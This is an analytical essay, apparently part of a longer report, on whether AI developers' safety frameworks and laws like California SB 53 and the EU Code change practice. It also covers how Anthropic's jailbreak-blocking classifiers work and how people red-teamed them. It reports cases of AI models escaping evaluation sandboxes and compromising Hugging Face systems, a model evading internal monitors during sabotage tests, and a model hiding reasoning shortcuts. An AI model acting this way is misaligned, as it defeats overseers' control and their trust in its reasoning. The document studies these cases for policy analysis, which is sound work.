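Version 2 was apparently still in force in early December 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. But OpenAI's September assessment of its new model still used Version 2's thresholds, and no replacement seems to have followed.

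The main change on paper was a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. By its own description, it documents "current technical and organizational processes", so it codifies existing practice. It does bring back something close to persuasion, which it calls harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and sets no levels for it.

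### Whether the text guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines how much Version 2 binds OpenAI. It draws on the concept of an affordance, which is what an object makes possible, easier or harder for its users, and sorts a policy's provisions by how strongly they direct the reader. A demand leaves the reader no alternative, while a request can be declined. A policy may also encourage an action or only allow it.

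On this classification, the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It does not guarantee the resources, independence or time that evaluation would need. It encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, as the company did with o1, which it had rated medium for persuasion. It also allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. It requests, but does not demand, that a board committee hold the chief executive to account. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework does not guarantee any mitigation practice.

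Version 2 has no Medium level, and OpenAI released o1 under the beta version of the framework, but the main point still holds because OpenAI can release any model below High without the safeguards that High requires. Coggins and colleagues are right that the chief executive makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains, though the board can reverse that decision.

The finding that the framework demands nothing is harder to interpret. Version 2 states that every covered model undergoes a set of tests before release, which reads like a demand. The finding seems to rest on a lack of enforcement, since Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, a company's own policy could never demand anything, even if the company changed its conduct greatly to follow it. The study gives good reason to think that OpenAI could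 evade its framework, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI would do without one.

The framework may still shape OpenAI's decisions, even though it requires little. Under Version 2, staff must write a report on each covered model's capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, another on its safeguards. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations. Once OpenAI publishes a rating, outsiders can ask whether the safeguards match it. The chief executive can overrule the advisers, but doing so is more awkward when the danger has been put in writing.

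OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework "guided us through other capability transitions", and points in particular to the biological safeguards the company announced in June 2025. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making its policy look useful. Cybersecurity is a better test of the framework's effect, because OpenAI gave dates and reasons for many of the safeguards.

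### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a summary on a software site, links the first safeguards to GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, and reports that OpenAI extended them to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in March. The safeguards included trained refusals, classifiers, and later searches for misuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, also rated High, OpenAI added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity.

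Some of OpenAI's models then escaped during cybersecurity evaluations that were run with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

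On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the incident. It paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary account.

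OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same Critical rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. The institute considered this evidence for the rating.

The standard release of Astra refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders to follow. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for security teams. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

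### What prompted the safeguards

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for the changes. The changes can be roughly divided between these two reasons using this account and the other announcements.

| Safeguard | Did Version 2 require it? | Main trigger | Earlier practice or notice |
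|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, classifiers and searches for misuse | Required sufficient misuse safeguards, but not these in particular | High rating | Refusals and classifiers in use for GPT-4 |
| Two-week pause in some training | Not at High | Incident | The beta treated pauses as a last resort |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | Network controls and workload isolation at High, in general terms | Incident, then possible Critical rating | Sandboxing listed as an example in 2025 |
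| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for Sol and stronger models | Not clearly | Incident | Some internal agents and training runs already monitored |
| Monitoring of all other Astra use with tools | Required sufficient safeguards during development, but not this one in particular | Possible Critical rating | Monitoring of agents listed as an example in 2025 |
| Limited access to advanced cyber abilities | Required sufficient misuse safeguards, but not this one in particular | Critical rating | Access for trusted users suggested in 2023 |

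Reinforcement learning, in the fourth row, is training by trial and reward. The label "not clearly" reflects a gap in the framework. At High, Version 2 required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and a test run is probably not a deployment, so OpenAI could leave the escaping model unmonitored without obviously breaking its policy. OpenAI closed the gap after the incident exposed it. The company estimates that running a model under the new monitoring system takes roughly 20 percent more computing power.

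The practice in the fifth row is easier to attribute to the framework. OpenAI says it extended monitoring from Astra's training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools after determining on August 7 that the model might be Critical. The incident alone had not led it to extend monitoring that far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that the framework requires safeguards for internal deployment, and describes a further tightening after the August 7 determination.

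OpenAI did not follow the most natural reading of the Critical clause. It paused some of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on August 28. This may be consistent with the clause if the requirements OpenAI wrote in August amount to the Critical standard it had to specify. But Version 2 did not include that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra reached it.

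The warning also came later than in the beta's hypothetical case, in which staff forecast a critical cybersecurity rating six months ahead and the company arranged safeguards before continuing. For Astra, OpenAI reported evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached "last night". Much of the work that followed therefore responded to a model that already existed.

It is also unclear whether the finished safeguards were good enough, because Version 2 gives outsiders no numerical threshold to check them against. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. It also never tried to break into surrounding systems in a simulation where Sol had tried in 56 percent of tests. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The company judged that its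 safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

Comparisons with competitors are of limited use. METR found that frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development, as OpenAI's does, and studying another company with a similar rule doesn't reveal what a developer would do without one. Anthropic provides a more useful comparison. In 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber abilities, and said its framework did not require this. A leading developer may therefore restrict such a model without a rule requiring it, which makes it harder to attribute the limits on access to Astra to OpenAI's framework.

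OpenAI would probably have discovered Astra's abilities without a framework, since it was testing GPT-4 for cyber risks before it had one. It also had strong reasons to be careful after its models had broken into another company's systems. In August, the framework most plausibly added a threshold that OpenAI had defined 16 months earlier. Once staff concluded that Astra might have crossed it, continuing as before would have meant ignoring a published instruction to halt. That pressure may explain why OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use rather than only its tool use in training and evaluations, but a company shaken by the incident might have taken the same step a few weeks later.

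## Frameworks of later adopters and the laws that require them

Most of the companies that followed Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks after promising governments that they would. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes expected of the companies, roughly that they manage severe risks, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

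The commitments had no legal force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Four large developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

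### The charge against the later frameworks

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A company that signed the Seoul commitments needed to publish a document by February 2025.
2. The cheapest document describes what the company already does.
3. A company with no strong reason to do more will publish the cheapest document.
4. So the later frameworks codify the status quo.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. Judging by the timing, these documents would probably have come later or not at all without the pledge.

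But the pledge did not in practice force anyone to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, names six signatories that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Writing nothing took the least effort, and these six faced few visible consequences for it. The companies that did publish presumably cared about their reputation with governments, customers or staff, which could also have led them to promise more than the minimum.

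A company can adopt a framework without changing much if the framework only writes down what the company already does, or if its demanding promises apply only to models much more dangerous than the company's current ones. The later frameworks contain a good deal of both.

### Google DeepMind from 2024 to Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind published its first framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. It probably knew the commitments were coming, but it didn't use the nine months they allowed for publishing a framework.

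Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that its framework built on its existing research on testing for critical capabilities and covered risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, each describe the minimum capability a model would need to play a role in causing severe harm.

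*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" and never "commit". The framework described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards on release but didn't connect them to test results, so no result would oblige Google to do anything in particular. The post concluded that the framework mostly explained Google's plans for dangerous-capability tests, which Google had covered in a paper two months earlier.

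I think this is right about safeguards. The firmest addition was a testing schedule. According to *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, Google would test at least after every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning. This was looser than Anthropic's fourfold rule. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the schedule with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

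Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Two months later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document on capabilities and risks, although it had promised at Seoul to make such information public. A spokesperson said that the model had gone through testing before release, which would mean that Google was following its process, but outsiders had no way to check this.

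In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Flynn, King and Dragan wrote that version 3.0 of Google's framework covers more risks and refines how the company assesses them. SaferAI compared version 3.0 with version 2.0 and found that several provisions had become vaguer or weaker.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
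| Safety cases | Google will update them through red-teaming and new threat models | Google may update them if monitoring after release shows a need |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | A small added risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The changes to Google's document reduce what it requires, but they don't prove that Google became less careful. SaferAI notes that a company may simplify its public text while keeping or even improving its internal process.

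Google published the current version, 3.1, on April 17, 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, calls it a meaningful improvement because it adds Tracked Capability Levels and recommends stronger security for some models. Tracked Capability Levels are lower thresholds for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. The higher security standard applies to models that criminals or terrorists could misuse, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The review also finds the new governance section thin, since it doesn't specify who can block a release.

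Much of the text still describes what Google already does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its mitigations "part of Google's comprehensive AI responsibility and safety practices" and says that Google's actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. It gives background checks as an example of the extra measures in the new security standard, but the section on misuse by insiders lists them among Google's "baseline controls", so at least one item in the new standard was already in place.

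Google's rules for accepting a risk go further in this direction. Google can skip the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place" and those mitigations match or exceed what other companies apply to similar models. It can therefore meet the requirement with existing practice, as long as its competitors do no better.

The clearest new duty concerns models that may be able to evade oversight. If a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk. These assessments must also cover high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This obligation is more definite than those in earlier versions of the framework,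 which treated misalignment as an exploratory subject.

Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's risks in weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, using the Critical Capability Levels in each area and the new tracked levels for weapons and loss of control. Google therefore used its April additions in an assessment within six months. Outside groups tested the model for misuse in weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, although the framework provides for external testing only "where appropriate".

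The assessment of AI research is a useful example because the threshold refers to Google's own progress. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, although parts of the work are becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google might not have published this analysis without a threshold to compare it with. But version 3.0 dropped the example of a doubling, so readers can't tell how much acceleration would have crossed the threshold.

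Some of Google's precautions have no basis in the framework's text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts visible in its written reasoning. The model discussed its shortcuts 61 percent less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The framework lists monitoring of that reasoning as a possible safeguard but has no rule to keep the reasoning honest, so Google's practice comes from its own research rather than the framework.

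### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other four frameworks also combine existing practices with new ones. The table compares one provision of each kind for all five companies, using version 3.1 of Google's framework and SaferAI's 2025 reading of the rest.

| Company | Describes a current process | Appears to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Relies on "Google's common security infrastructure" | "Periodic residual risk assessments" for models capable of stealth |
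| Meta | Uses "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" | Stops developing a model at the critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | "Broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit" | Tests models again at least every six months, to allow for better fine-tuning and tools |
| Amazon | Works through the Frontier Model Forum "to share threat patterns and indicators" | Testers "will report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds" a threshold |
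| xAI | "Seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models" | Protects staff who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

The right-hand column is less certain than it looks, because Amazon's testers may well have told senior managers about alarming results before any document required it. Meta's entry in the middle column is also uncertain, because a company can describe a process in the present tense on the day it starts. Even so, the frameworks fairly consistently add thresholds, and required actions when a model crosses them, to older material on security, corporate oversight and general care.

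The frameworks also add less where they repeat earlier promises. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, had already agreed to red-team for severe risks when they signed the White House commitments, so repeating this in their frameworks adds nothing to planned practice. xAI never signed those commitments, so its framework could have added the most.

Meta's promise to stop development is the most demanding item in the table, but SaferAI notes that it applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If Meta trained a model that could automate a serious cyberattack a month after a competitor released one that could do the same, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attack, and the rule might not apply. This makes the promise much easier to keep for a company that is usually somewhat behind the leaders.

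Amazon's rule is more modest but probably has more effect. It requires the report to go to the executive in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel, so none of them can plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

xAI provides the best evidence for the sceptic. Its February 2025 draft committed it to let outside red teams test its safeguards. The final version, in August, says that xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became a statement that xAI may do so. According to SaferAI, the final version also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft, and Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. METR still counts xAI's framework among those with thresholds, so the two groups evidently apply different standards.

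xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20, the same month as the final framework. It says that xAI adds safeguards to make the model refuse requests that lower the barriers to making weapons. Like Google, xAI also uses filters against biological misuse, so the company was doing some real safety work. But where its draft asked for more than this, xAI changed the text.

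### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study is the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks contain. The researchers adapted an ideal risk management system from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided it into 65 weighted criteria across four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another did it for the fourth, governance. Two more checked the scores for consistency.

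| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Among the companies discussed here, Meta scored 21 percent overall, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18, and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

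The researchers calculated the figures in the last column by taking the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and combining them with the usual weights. A company that copied the best provisions of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow board committees, risk officers and audits from banking or aviation. The 54 percent score is good evidence that most companies could promise much more without inventing anything, but weaker evidence that those promises are feasible in practice. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five companies SaferAI considers the leaders in capability, and companies with less dangerous models may find it easy to make promises they won't soon have to keep.

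The scores compare each framework with an ideal, so they don't show how far it goes beyond what the company did before. SaferAI gives the example of Anthropic's open-ended red-teaming, which the company described in a 2022 research paper. Anthropic gets no credit for it in the study because it isn't in the framework. Adding a paragraph about the practice would have raised Anthropic's score, even if the company had changed nothing it did.

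Conversely, a company with almost no safety work might publish a short framework, start testing its models because of it, and score only 10 percent, yet have changed its practice more than a company that scores 34 percent. The study also assesses whether a provision is present, not how good it is, so a threshold set uselessly high still earns points. SaferAI states most of these limits itself. Its comparisons of successive versions of a framework are more relevant here because they compare a company with its own past, though only in its written commitments.

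### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now require frameworks, and they differ in how much they say about the contents.

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply mitigations, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights, and manage risks from their own internal use of models. They must publish significant changes to the framework within 30 days and give their reasons. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a violation of its own framework, though SaferAI notes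 that it is legally unclear what would count as one.

The law lets the developer decide where to set the thresholds and how strong the mitigations should be. A company could comply by accurately describing what it already does under each heading.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. As of early December 2026, it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

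The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. Developers that follow the Code must define levels of risk, justify which levels they consider acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

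Parts of version 3.1 of Google's framework seem to come from these rules. Google says it will review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined", which closely follows the wording of the EU Code. The GovAI review also says that the new text makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations. If the law prompted the change, whatever it added to Google's practice should be credited to the law rather than to the voluntary framework that records it.

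### Whether the laws only enact common practice

Critics say that these rules mostly require what leading developers already do. The best evidence on this comes from Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

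The finding supports the critics up to a point. Most of what the EU was proposing had some precedent in the industry, so the leading companies would not have had to do something entirely unfamiliar to follow the Code. But a relevant passage may cover only part of a measure, and the researchers say that their comparison doesn't indicate legal compliance. They also counted promises as well as practices, which matters a lot because most companies had published little to show that they kept their White House promise on weight security. And the study used a draft, which the EU revised before publishing the final Code in July 2025.

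If five companies have set a precedent, the law could still change what the others do. This is the first half of the usual reply to the critics, which is that a legal minimum binds the companies that lag behind and stops the leaders from retreating.

There is decent evidence that the new requirements go beyond what lagging developers did voluntarily. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Both had promised this kind of transparency, and neither faced a penalty beyond bad press. A developer covered by California's law would now risk a fine for doing this. Mistral, one of the six companies that never published the framework they promised at Seoul, has signed the EU Code, which requires one. But California's revenue threshold excludes many smaller developers, and a $1 million fine is small for any company above it.

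There is weaker evidence that these laws prevent companies from weakening their frameworks. California law lets a company lower its own standards if it publishes the new text with a justification and then follows it. Under that law, Google and xAI could still have made their 2025 changes, but they would have had to explain them, which SaferAI found they had not clearly done. The EU Code is a stronger barrier because a framework well behind those of other companies would be hard to call state of the art. But that standard depends on what other companies do, so it would fall if they all weakened their frameworks together.

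Fines for breaking one's own framework could encourage vagueness, because a company's lawyers will be more comfortable with "may" than with "will" once the state can enforce the wording. The 2025 revisions at xAI and Google came shortly before California's governor signed the bill, which is consistent with this explanation, but no public evidence shows that the bill was the reason for them.

A framework that only describes its developer's existing practice could also have a large effect on other companies, through legislation. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, has observed that governments can more easily require practices that companies already carry out, because officials can see that the practices are feasible and the companies that follow them have less reason to oppose the law. SaferAI similarly argues that once one company has made a commitment, others find it harder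 to claim that it is impractical. Anthropic benefits from this view of frameworks, but the drafting of the laws fits it well. California's list of topics looks much like the contents of the frameworks that companies had already published.

The same mechanism limits what the law can add, because it leaves out whatever the leading companies have promised but not done. At Seoul, the signatories promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was similar, but legislators gave it up and kept the duty to publish a framework.

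## Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons and stop the model's response when they find it. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave these filters as an example. This is the best-documented claim that a framework caused a developer to add a safeguard, although nearly all of the documentation comes from Anthropic.

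### What the ASL-3 standard asked for

By 2025, the policy was at version 2.2, which required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 had one standard for protecting the model's weights and another, the deployment standard, for preventing misuse. The deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists seven criteria and the measures the company took to meet them.

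| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map the ways someone could misuse the model for a catastrophe | Consultations with biosecurity experts |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers of protection | Filters on top of refusal training, plus later monitoring |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests before release and rewards for outsiders who break the filters |
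| Rapid remediation | Find and fix breaches promptly | Retraining the filters on variations of a known attack |
| Monitoring | Decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | Slower, more accurate classifiers that review past conversations |
| Trusted users | Set rules for lifting the safeguards | Manual vetting of customers with a legitimate need |
| Outside platforms | Meet the same criteria where partners host the model | The same filters on every platform |

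The text leaves a lot to judgment. Unlike the 2023 version, it doesn't specify how many hours of expert red-teaming a model should withstand, and it sets no pass mark.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the standard can reasonably be read in several ways. The company chose a reading that required it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get a biological or chemical weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejected stricter readings, such as ones that would require it to block every path to harm or stop every attack.

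Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. But the standard required something the company couldn't do when it made the commitment. In 2023, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic took the standard to mean that it had to make such jailbreaks rare and hard to find. On that reading, the commitment went beyond codifying existing practice.

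### How the filters work

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. They are language models trained to judge whether a conversation gives someone forbidden help. To train them, Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic's blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

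A language model then writes large numbers of questions and answers, both permitted and prohibited. The researchers vary these examples, for instance by translating them, and add harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers learn to recognize ordinary use. If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the constitution and generate new examples without collecting real requests for help with weapons.

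The original system has an input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cutoff, the system stops the answer. Lowering the cutoff blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework.

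### Blocked attacks, wrongful refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it, and about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because it expected a novice to need reliable answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

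The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

The team then built a cheaper and less restrictive version. They tested it on thousands of computer-generated attacks aimed at questions about chemical weapons.

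| Measure | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The researchers discarded attacks that failed on a model with no safety training, so the 86 percent doesn't mean that most attacks on Claude worked. The rise in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations was small enough to be due to chance, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

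These two experiments tested different systems, so their results can't be combined. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused 44 percent of traffic, while the practical version had faced only automated attacks. When Anthropic opened a version of the filters to the public for a week in February 2025, 339 people took part and four got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be universal. According to Anthropic, each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. This is close to the "many dozens of hours" in the 2023 policy, but under that policy the experts were supposed to fail.

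In a smaller comparison that is more relevant to existing practice, Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the attempts from the human test against several versions of the model. About 16 percent succeeded on a model with no safety training and about 14 percent on one trained to refuse harmful requests. With an input classifier, the figure fell to 2 percent, and with both classifiers to 0.5 percent. On this sample, refusal training, which all leading developers were doing by 2023, made little difference compared with the new filters.

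Anthropic had run some classifiers on Claude since before its first policy, so the general idea was not new. But Sharma and colleagues say the version of Claude most people used in early 2025 relied solely on refusal training, so the older classifiers apparently did not block such attacks as they happened.

### Later versions

A year later, Anthropic's researchers had greatly reduced the computation the filters needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the old design with three newer ones. They counted a breach as serious if a tester's method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

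| Design | Computing cost relative to the old design | Serious breaches | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

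A probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It costs almost nothing because the model produces that activity anyway. In the final design, the probe checks everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those cases, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system needs roughly 1 percent extra computing in total, down from 23.7 percent. It also reports an 87 percent drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the old design on real traffic, it refused 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third.

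The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears from the table, because the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between the newer designs. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

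The policy may add less today because the filter now costs less to run. If a filter raises computing costs by nearly a quarter, a manager who wants to save money has an obvious reason to remove it, and a public commitment may be what keeps it in place. Anthropic might well keep a filter that adds only 1 percent, even without a policy.

### Activating ASL-3 without a clear answer

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 in February 2025, after concluding that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. But the model had improved on some of the relevant tests, and after the launch Anthropic decided to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next and most advanced model, even if it had not determined by then that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start learning from errors in how they worked.

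That model was Claude Opus 4, which clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 but acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it. The announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, added that the company might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

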